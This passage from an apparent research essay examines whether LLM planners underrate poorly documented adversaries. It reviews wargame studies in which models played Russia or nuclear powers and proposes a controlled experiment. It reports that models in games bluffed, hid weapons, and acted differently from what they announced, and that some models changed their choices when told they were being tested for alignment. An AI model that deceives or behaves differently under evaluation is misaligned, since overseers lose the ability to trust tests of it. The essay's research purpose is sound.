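These models are much weaker than the ones that broke even in the card games, so the gap may have narrowed. If it persists, it complicates any test for legibility bias, because a planner could rate the couriers too low even though its internal activity contained a more accurate rating, and its plan might not match either rating.

### Disguising a familiar game

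Researchers who want to separate recall from reasoning often take a well-known game and change how it looks. Rada and Lisý (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without the board. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. Another presents the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

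The disguises mostly did not ruin the models' play, which suggests that the models had not merely remembered good positions. Two of the weaker models got noticeably worse in the version with larger numbers, and one of them, GPT-OSS, fell from 90% good moves to 78%. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 96% to 99%, although it mentioned tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. It might have recognised the game more often without mentioning it.

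Familiarity with a game did not guarantee good play either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four against a search program of moderate strength. None of them won, and they usually lost early. Connect Four is a famous children's game with a published solution, while the card games in the tournament were new to everyone. The comparison is imperfect because Connect Four requires looking further ahead, but the amount written about a game is a poor guide to how well a model will play it.

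Written examples can even make models perform worse. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find the equilibrium of small games with freshly drawn payoffs. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut success from 34% to 10%, possibly because the models copied the pattern of the examples instead of calculating. A planner with case studies of naval blockades might likewise treat the port as if it matched one of them. That would be a reason to expect legibility bias, but the test used tables of numbers and had no famous or obscure opponents.

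A military version of these disguises would describe the same opponent, with the same people, weapons and supplies, once as a regular battalion and once as a militia. Li and colleagues removed the names but kept each war's own circumstances, so their scenarios differ in far more than the label. An experiment that isolated the bias would have to keep the scenarios equally difficult.

### Opponents that are not on the list

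All these tests identify the players to the model. In the card games, each model received the full rulebook and, at every turn, a list of legal moves. The opponent's cards were hidden, but the deck was known to contain eight cards, so the model could list the possibilities and assign each a probability. A planner cannot do the same for an actor it has not considered, such as a courier.

The more warlike benchmarks have the same limit. The units in Yin and colleagues' wargame belong to 23 fixed subclasses. In one *RTSGameBench* (2026) task, an agent must attack a fortified base it cannot see at first, so it has to scout, infer what is defending the base and build a suitable force. This is a fair test of reasoning from partial evidence, but the game defines every type of unit and which types beat which. *Age of LLM* (2026) also hides the opponent's moves, but its game has exactly two sides.

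Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated a crisis among six anonymous states to measure how often models would attack civilians. Each state chose from 30 possible actions. The military targets were an airbase, a naval vessel, a weapons factory, a command bunker and a missile site. These suited a study of the laws of war in an air conflict. But a model that concluded that couriers kept the enemy fighting could not have acted on that conclusion, and its choices would have looked exactly like those of a model that considered only ships and airbases.

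Even when a model knows who all the actors are, its predictions are much less accurate if it doesn't know what they will do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which players representing early twentieth-century European powers write their orders in secret and reveal them together. GPT-6 Luna predicted the exact result 29.1% of the time when it saw every player's orders, and 6.7% of the time when it saw only one player's. A player the model didn't know about would presumably reduce accuracy further, but Diplomacy has no such players, so the test didn't measure this.

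Benchmark designers need to know what a good answer looks like in order to mark one, so they can write marking schemes only for actors they have thought of. These are likely to be actors they have read about. Scores on such tests therefore do not show whether a model would miss an irregular opponent's couriers.

Letting models write freely only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues asked for original plans and told models not to pick from the sample options, so a model could have proposed finding out who was supplying the rebels. But the marking scheme rewards hitting the priority targets with the right forces at the right time. A plan that sends a patrol to look for an unknown supplier might earn no marks, or even lose some for wasting troops. In open-ended wargames, an umpire can at least decide what such a patrol would find.

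## Language models as adversaries in wargames

A model that plays the enemy in a wargame has to choose the enemy's moves turn by turn, which may reveal more about how it expects the enemy to behave than a plan against that enemy would. Wargamers increasingly use models to play the enemy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has a new laboratory for games with language models, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner rates models as "decent (not perfect)" at playing the Red cell, the team that acts as the opponent. If a model's moves for a militia never include using couriers, its plans against that militia might well fail to account for them too.

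### The first experiments

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work, although the models they tested are long out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight nation-states. All five models escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Elbaum and Panter add that the escalation was unpredictable.

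*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts. When they simulated a discussion within a team, the team members agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the players' backgrounds to the models made no significant difference, even with descriptions as extreme as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath". A model that plays those two alike is unlikely to distinguish a cautious militia leader from a reckless one.

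Concern about machines in wargames predates language models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, which found that computer assistance could make play more rational but also lead to more use of nuclear weapons.

### A simulated Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which ChatGPT played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the results. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort, and NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 countries played NATO and had half an hour each turn to decide on a response by majority. ChatGPT received the same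 scenario and made one national decision per turn for five turns. A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors.

ChatGPT put pressure on the NATO players. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some attachés wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument.

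The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found ChatGPT's behaviour as Russia coherent and in many ways recognisably Russian, but too rational. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion. It also never used private contacts between heads of state, which the experts consider typical of Russia in a crisis. One expert compared Russia's real approach to escalation to a repeated game of chicken. The simulated Russian state also ran too smoothly, without supply problems, corruption or subordinates who hid bad news.

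These judgements come from a single game with an old model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0. No human team played Russia for comparison, and the reviewers knew they were judging a machine, so they may have been quick to notice machine-like logic. Experts can also be wrong about what is realistic, as the forecasts of a quick Russian victory in 2022 showed.

### What the prompt left out

Wolfe traces many of the faults to the institute's prompt. The institute gave each Russian institution a numerical weight and told ChatGPT to balance Russia's goals against the risks.

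| Missing from ChatGPT's play | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Putin's personal style and appetite for risk | The largest weight for Putin's regime, but no description of how Putin makes decisions |
| Brinkmanship | A penalty for escalation |
| Military intelligence | Weights for two other intelligence services |
| Reasons for choosing one move over another | A request for a short rationale, but not for the alternatives |
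| Corruption and supply problems | Little or nothing, because the designers expected ChatGPT to know about them |

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, plays a large part in the country's cyber operations, disinformation and covert action. Wolfe suggests that leaving it out of the prompt may have led ChatGPT to use too few aggressive, deniable operations. People made this omission, but ChatGPT did not correct it, even though American prosecutors have charged GRU officers by name and journalists have written about the agency at length. The model seems to have worked with the list of institutions it received, much as the students with the car diagram did.

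The missing corruption and supply problems are better evidence that the model failed, since the designers had relied on its own knowledge. But a shortage of text can't explain this failure either, because the press covered the Russian army's corruption and breakdowns extensively after 2022. ChatGPT may have written orders as a staff officer would, assuming that people would carry them out. In many wargames, the umpire decides when an order goes wrong.

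The lack of private contacts between leaders fits legibility bias better. Private calls between presidents often leave no public record, so a model's training text would have contained far more public diplomacy, such as protests at the UN. However, Wolfe blames the prompt, which described Russia as a set of institutions rather than as one man's regime. The players were also attachés, so the game had no Western heads of state for Putin to call. One game isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

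The game also cannot show why ChatGPT was so rational. The penalty for escalation rewarded caution, and Wolfe thinks models also tend toward reasonable, consensus answers because of the text they learn from. Running the game again without the penalty would help separate the two effects.

### Covert action

Even without the GRU, ChatGPT readily ordered covert action, including deniable underwater operations near the platform and around undersea cables. It also described naval moves as protection for civilian research. The reviewers found its tendency toward ambiguity realistic, which counts against the idea that models use only open, conventional force.

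ChatGPT may have been repeating published analysis, though, rather than showing any insight into Russia. Since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, analysts have written extensively about its "hybrid" tactics, which combine military, economic and covert pressure short of open war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a similar habit in Napoleonic wargames, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game world.

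The game also pushed ChatGPT toward such tactics. Wolfe thinks the escalation penalty favored pressure short of open conflict. The scenario also opened with an ambiguous move, a drilling platform under naval escort.

Models do use secrecy in games unrelated to Russia. In *Age of LLM*, they tended to conceal the building of a missile silo but announce the launch, and they bluffed without being told to deceive. They may have worked out when secrecy helps, or learned it from the many stories and histories in which somebody hides a weapon. In the same game, they were poor at tracking what the opponent had hidden. Errors about the hidden board or the state of the game accounted for 58% of their illegal moves. So a model might hide its own forces competently and still misjudge an opponent's.

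A model with legibility bias should be able to play covert Russian operations well, because they are among the best-documented covert operations in the world, even though Russia tries to conceal them. The couriers are both hidden and undocumented, so ChatGPT's performance as Russia is weak evidence of how it would play the militia that depends on them.

### Do models expect people to be rational?

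The experts' complaint about an overly rational Russia matches a finding from psychology. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. Many people would prefer a guaranteed $45 to a coin flip for $100, for example, although the coin flip is worth $50 on average. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average value more often than people actually did. The models also favored that option more than people did when told to choose as a person would.

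People make a similar assumption about each other. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with human answers. Human planners may therefore share this bias and may not notice it in a model's assessment.

Gambling for money is very different from commanding a militia, and these models are now old. Models also don't assume that everyone is rational. In the N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 based its plan on the rebels behaving irrationally. Models may expect too much calculation from governments and too little from irregular groups. That would make militias look less dangerous, but one plan is not enough evidence to establish it.

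### Forecasts in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a much more detailed record of how models judge their opponents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

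Payne gave every action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, began at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models received only verbal descriptions of the actions. The table shows how far their forecasts were from what the opponent did.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
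| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias (positive if it expected too little aggression) | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Average error when it expected too little aggression | 172 | 135 | 179 |

An error of 85 points is small relative to the full scale, but the scale's steps are uneven. A model that expected major conventional operations (80 points) and faced nuclear signalling would be wrong by 45 points. If it faced a tactical nuclear strike, it would be wrong by at least 370. Many quiet turns can keep the average error low and hide the few errors that decide a game. A forecaster who always expected the opponent to repeat its last move might also do fairly well.

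The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats and forecast a conventional attack for the final turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign.

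In a third game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne concludes that the models could identify a danger without including it in their forecasts. However, Gemini's forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen, which was a final nuclear warning. A random accident built into the simulation turned that warning into all-out war, making Gemini's error look larger than it was.

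GPT-5.2 also seemed to judge Claude by its own standards. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further when they were high. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls that mistake projection, because Claude was exceeding its announcements on purpose. Yet in another assessment GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent would skip steps "when it suits them", so it could sometimes recognise a deliberate strategy.

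These mistakes show how a record can mislead when circumstances change, but they are not legibility bias, since both sides had full profiles and a record of each other's moves. A planner that knows only that the militia has never tried to storm the port might underrate the militia in the same way, just before it runs out of money and has to act.

Payne's games included the leadership psychology that was missing from the Arctic game. The models received a profile of each of the two leaders, one of whom had a reputation for unpredictability. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. At least one recent model can therefore use a leader's personality, unlike the models in *Human vs. Machine*. A description of Putin's habits might have made ChatGPT's Russia more volatile, although GPT-5.2's results suggest that this would depend on the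 model.

### Threats in public, doubts in private

Press coverage of Payne's study focused on how readily the models used nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute this to the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat.

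Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely reach the training data. A model would therefore learn what states threaten to do but miss much of what restrains them. This problem is similar to legibility bias, but it concerns intent rather than strength.

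The forecasts only partly fit this argument. If the training text had taught every model that states mean their nuclear threats, GPT-5.2 should not have repeatedly underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. Gemini did make the expected error of overestimating its opponents' aggression.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the games is responsible instead. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a list, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which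 difference mattered.

Payne's own results give them some support. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its training was the same in both, so training alone can't explain the difference. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and a bias learned from text might appear only when a model is about to lose.

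### The case for and against AI players

Panda and Reddie think that people who use models as players misunderstand what wargames are for. The games exist to show how people reason under pressure, so a game between models provides information only about models. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's options and analyse notes afterwards.

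Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that models have no grudges or personal loyalties and that they draw on far more information than any human player. This extra information makes them less realistic stand-ins for people, since a real militia leader has read much less than a language model but knows the local hill roads much better.

Supporters mostly point to cost and variety. CSIS expects that giving more people access to AI wargames would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that players in older automated games could do only what the programmers had thought of and had time to code, while a language model can attempt anything it can describe. In principle, a model playing the militia could therefore invent a courier network that the designers had never considered.

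Turn Zero also notes that human games are usually run only once or twice, while a model can play a scenario thousands of times under different conditions. Repetition reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove bias. League and Dawson compare rerunning one model to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. If a model's play never includes couriers, a thousand games will give a very precise picture of a war without them. League and Dawson still favour AI players, partly because governments are likely to take advice from such systems and need to know their biases. They propose comparing different models and prompts, and checking the results against something outside the models.

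Matlin and Riedl (2026) take the most restrictive view in *Position*. They argue that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or policy without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check and that shows the system is safe for that use. Until such a case exists, they would use these games only to find faults in AI systems that influence decisions. They list five ways the games can fail, including a failure of strategic imagination.

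They argue that a model's language can determine both what an actor tries and what then happens in the simulated world. In the port example, the model playing the militia might never suggest using couriers, and the model acting as umpire might let the shelling continue for months without requiring an explanation of how the militia got its orders. Nobody would see an error, because the game would be internally consistent. This warning is based on reasoning rather than experiments, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

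*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes up the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin's view that umpires are the dominant players in a game. Epstein had AI models umpire the same 378 moves twice, with the same dice rolls. When a model set the difficulty of each move itself, 14–16% of the outcomes changed on the second attempt, compared with 3–6% when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook. The rulebook made the models more consistent, but Epstein did not measure whether their rulings were right.

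### Who gets to play

As in the scored tests of military reasoning, the designers of these games usually choose the actors in advance, often from a very narrow range. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises one of two invented countries competing for a resource called "oranium", and it can only pick a level of pressure from 0 to 10. This design suits the study's purpose of testing whether a model's choice depends on the language of the prompt, but it gives the model no way to mention other actors, such as smugglers.

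| Study | Who could act | What the researchers mainly examined |
|---|---|---|
| *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* | Eight states | Escalation |
| *Human vs. Machine* | The United States and China | Differences from human experts |
| Payne | Two nuclear powers | Escalation, deception and forecasts |
| League and Dawson | Two nuclear powers | Escalation |
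| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Two states | Pressure level chosen in each language |
| Wolfe | Russia and NATO | Realism, as judged by experts |

Like the fixed list of targets in Drinkall's simulation, a measure of escalation can't reveal whether a model has forgotten an actor.

Designers can include players other than states. The game that Epstein used has seven roles, none of them a state, including a regulator, a group of investigators and a group of sceptics. Its players followed a script, so it did not test how a model would play those roles. Volko Ruhnke's board game *Andean Abyss* (2012) has four sides: the Colombian government, the FARC guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the drug cartels. Having a language model play the government could test whether it gives the cartels enough attention, but not whether it would have thought of them by itself.

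Games run by people have blind spots as well. In Millennium Challenge 2002, for instance, the organisers limited what Red could do after its early success. League and Dawson point out that players' backgrounds and moods affect the results in ways that are hard to control, and that games push people to act more than real crises do. Downes-Martin, quoted by Epstein, warns that methods which assume the situation is already understood "preclude the discovery of insights". That warning applies to any fixed list of players, whether a person or a model wrote it.

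Outside reviewers can catch some omissions. In the Arctic game, they noticed the GRU's absence because specialists on Russia know the agency well. The same review would probably not have caught the couriers' absence, since only people from the villages along their route could have pointed it out.

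## An experiment that would isolate the bias

Nobody appears to have measured legibility bias directly in a planning agent. Meng and colleagues came closest when they sorted the errors that language models made when analysing cyberattacks. They traced failures to over-represented sources in 7.7% of cases for general-purpose models and 4.7% for specialised security agents. But they did not give a model the same threat with heavy and light coverage, so these figures don't show whether the models underrated poorly documented attackers.

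A direct test would need three parts, because a planner can misread a file with little information, misjudge a real group, or fail to think of an actor at all. This section proposes a design.

### Invented actors

In the first part, the planner would defend a fictional port against four armed groups and divide 100 points of defence among them. It would read a dossier on each group. One group, the target, would have a short and a long dossier, both containing the same facts about the group's fighters, weapons, money and aims. The short version might be half a page of plain notes. The long one would spread those facts over ten pages, in the style of an official assessment, with several reprints of the same report. The planner would see the two versions in separate sessions, with everything else unchanged. If it gave the target 28 points with the long dossier and 22 with the short one, the difference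 would be 6.

The groups' technology, formality and concealment would vary independently. Two settings for each would give eight kinds of group, and each kind would appear with both dossiers. A planner that merely underrated groups with old rifles would then give them few points whichever dossier it read. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this method to study decisions to start a war, with all 32 combinations of five features such as the chance of success. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) uses matched pairs of patients to look for bias in how models allocate hospital beds. Further versions of the dossier could change its length, repetition and style one at a time to find out which matters.

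Invented groups keep the planner from recalling a real war. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) used invented states for the same reason when comparing simulations in English and Turkish. An invented name can still resemble a real one, so the researchers should check what each model associates with each name. *Format as a Prior* (2025) asked each model about each claim 16 times and kept only the claims the model never reproduced. It also shuffled the order of the evidence.

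The names should rotate among the groups too. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that giving software tools threatening names instead of neutral ones made attacks on GPT-5-mini less successful. Harmless names of a similar form seem to have had much of the same effect.

### Copies that add no evidence

If the long dossier contained more evidence than the short one, a good reasoner should respond to it. In the earlier example, 90 independent reports raised the estimate of a group's capability from 24 to 56, but 90 copies of one report would leave it at 24. Reports that are partly related fall in between. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for *k* reports whose errors are equally large and equally correlated:

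equivalent number of independent reports = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3, 90 reports carry only about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, which would justify an estimate of about 31. The researchers should use exact copies, because the correct estimate is unclear when the articles are merely similar.

Even exact reprints can carry information if editors reprint only stories they trust, and a dossier's length can carry information if analysts write more about dangerous groups. The dossiers should therefore state that an automatic feed produced the reprints and that a clerk chose the long or short format at random. A reader may also have good reason to trust a ministry more than a villager, so the versions with and without official style should cite the same source with the same record of accuracy.

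Copies have misled models in simpler tests. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
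| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated text may influence a model more than the number of people it comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models usually preferred a government source to a social media user. Naming two users above a single table of facts changed little, but printing the table twice reversed the preference, even when both copies came from the same user. These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and they are now old.

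The best current models do much better when a prompt tells them how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reliability of the reports and how closely those from the same source were connected. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers. When the prompt described the connection only in words, they were that precise in only 319 and 435 out of 998 answers, respectively. A planner might therefore pass the test when its dossiers label the copies but fail when they don't, so the experiment should include both kinds of dossier.

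A model can also recognise a weakness in its evidence and still not act on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) swapped the track records of two sources that disagreed. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, but the swap reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time and had no net effect on Qwen's. The researchers should therefore ask the planner, in a separate session, which reports are copies. This would help distinguish a planner that missed the copying from one that noticed it and gave the group extra points anyway.

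### How many pairs

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence had nearly the same effect, at 14.1%. The port experiment would need similar baselines, such as a reworded short dossier and one padded with facts about the weather. Random shifts should mostly cancel out in an average of many differences, but they make those differences more variable and so increase the number of pairs needed:

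pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences ÷ effect to detect)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points and the researchers want to detect an effect of 3 points, they need (2.8 × 5)² = 196 pairs for each planner. An average difference of zero would then rule out an effect larger than about 2 points.

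The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check. If it were 25, the experiment would need about 544 pairs. Even at 15, testing whether the effect is 3 points larger for low-tech groups than for high-tech ones would take about 784 pairs, because the test compares two halves of the sample.

The planner needs 196 different scenarios, because repeated runs of a single scenario would all share its quirks. Repeating each scenario can only make the result for that scenario more precise. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers to each scenario and adjusted its margins of error because those answers were related.

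Current models would probably realise the groups are invented. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model gave invented entities an average 0.8% chance of being real, compared with 94.6% for real ones. This would favour one group over another only if a longer dossier made a group seem more real, so the researchers should also ask the model how likely each group is to be real.

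The part of the experiment that uses invented groups could show that documentation alone changes how a planner allocates its defences. It can't measure the effect of training, because the model's training data would contain nothing about these groups.

### Forecasts about real groups

The second part would test whether the bias matters for real groups. The planner would receive documents written up to a fixed date about several hundred groups, and estimate the chance that each carries out a major attack in the six months after that date. The researchers would then compare outcomes for well-documented and poorly documented groups with the same estimate, as the calibration definition requires. For example, if 20% of the well-documented groups rated at 20% attacked, but 30% of the poorly documented ones did, the planner would have a legibility bias of 10 percentage points. Detecting a gap of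 that size with the same 80% power would require about 290 groups of each kind, and more if many of them are fighting in the same war.

The outcomes must come after the model's training data ends, or the model may remember them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) counts a question as clean only if its outcome came after that point. It also treats the end of training as uncertain, which is a good reason to leave out events close to that date. Remembered outcomes could look like legibility bias, because a model would remember the attacks of famous groups and appear unusually accurate about them.

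Search can leak outcomes even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A search about the hills above the port might similarly rank a village first because a courier was later arrested there. An archive saved on the forecast date would avoid this.

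*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also warns against writing questions from later news, because news reports events that happened and rarely mentions those that did not. The researchers should therefore choose the groups before the six months begin. They could measure how well documented each group is by counting earlier articles about it or, for an open model such as OLMo, by counting its mentions in the training text, as Mozafari and colleagues did.

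Unreported attacks, which also complicated the test across 22 countries, could hide the bias. Suppose the planner gives some obscure groups a 20% chance each of attacking, and 30% of them do attack, but the records include only half of the attackers. The recorded rate would be 15%, so the planner would seem to overrate groups that it actually underrates. It would be safer to measure outcomes that leave traces regardless of press coverage, such as port closures, which shipping records would show.

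A gap in this part would not prove that sparse documentation caused the errors, because obscure groups differ from famous ones in many other ways. But if the invented-actor test showed an effect in the same direction, documentation would be a much more convincing explanation.

### A scenario with no list

In the third part, the planner would learn only that a militia is shelling the port and that the government wants to keep it open. It would then have to name up to perhaps 20 people and organisations that matter. Without a limit, it could include the couriers simply by listing every trade in the district. Local experts would draw up the correct list beforehand. These experts should include people such as lorry drivers and shopkeepers from the hills, because a panel of foreign academics may have relied on the same books the model was trained on.

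The experts will miss some actors too. If they work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one expert names 20 actors, another names 15, and 10 names appear on both lists. The first expert found 10 of the second's 15, so if the lists are independent, the first found an estimated two-thirds of all the actors, which puts the total at about 30. The two experts named 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both experts are likely to know the prominent actors.

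The experiment should score documented and obscure actors separately, and count wrong entries. In the test by Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4's lists of facts were less complete for obscure subjects than for famous ones, but their precision was similar, at 76% and 79%. A planner's list could likewise be accurate and still leave out the couriers. An answer such as "somebody must be carrying the militia's orders, but I don't know who" deserves partial credit, since a commander could act on it.

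Using language models to grade these answers would be risky, because they may share the planner's blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, by the same formula as for related reports. All nine were wrong on 51 items. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ten other models, which were worth 3.5 judges even when they all agreed. Human graders could instead match the planner's answers to the experts' list without knowing whether a model or a person wrote each one.

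This part could show which actors a planner fails to mention, but not whether the planner had never learned of the couriers or had judged them unimportant. A follow-up question that named the couriers would help distinguish those two explanations. This part also could not show whether mentioning the couriers would have improved the plan.

### Planners that know they are being tested

A planner may behave differently if it recognises a test. Chupilkin added one sentence to the war scenarios, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing to start a war, and average willingness fell by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of them, but with the added sentence civilian casualties became the most important for 12.

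In the port experiment, a shift in the planner's scores that affected both versions of a dossier equally would cancel out. But if the planner guessed that the test was about obscure groups, it might score those groups higher than it usually would. The researchers should never mention bias, and should present the task as ordinary planning. They could also measure how obvious the test is with the tools in Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), *EvalDetectBench*. Recognizing a test may not always change a model's behavior, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

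### A human comparison group

Military analysts should also do all three parts. If they too favour the group with the long dossier by 3 points, replacing them with the planner would not make this bias worse. There is some reason to expect that they will favour it, since people tend to rate repeated claims as truer than new ones.

An analyst who had read one version of a dossier would notice the second, so each analyst should see only one version of each scenario. A model doesn't need this restriction because it can read the two versions in separate sessions with no memory carried over. If individual allocations have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 392 allocations for each version, or roughly 100 analysts in total with eight scenarios each. The exact number depends on how closely each analyst's answers are correlated.

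Both groups should also rate each dossier's accuracy and the importance of the group it describes. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models a simulated news feed that kept repeating one statement. Gemma-3-4b-it then rated the repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher in general, including for importance, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. A planner could therefore give a much-reported group extra points because it believes the reports more, or because the group seems more important.

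### Overcorrection and the cost of each error

A planner warned about legibility bias may overcorrect and exaggerate hidden threats. In the invented-actor test, it would give the target more points with the short dossier than with the long one. Among real groups it rated equally strong, the obscure ones would turn out to be weaker. In the open-ended test, it would list many actors who do not exist or do not matter. Some scenarios should therefore contain no hidden network, for example because a well-known lorry company supplies the militia. *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with epistemic Wargaming* (2026) proposes something similar for human players, who face several plausible crises of which only one is decisive.

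Warnings have caused overcorrection in related tests. The note about a shared source made Gemini 2.5 Pro give three reports less weight than a single one. It treated true claims about invented people nearly the same way, although one source is still some evidence. This was partly because it had to answer true or false. When given a third option, it answered "unsure" every time.

Shao and colleagues tried telling models to count each source only once. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and three reports from one source support it, each with a 65% chance of being right. If the reports' errors are independent, the claim has an 86% chance of being true, but counting the source once gives only 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without the instruction, which made their answers worse when errors were independent. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5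 when the reports were copies or nearly so, but made its answers worse when they were independent or only loosely related. Developers should therefore measure a planner's bias before they try to correct it.

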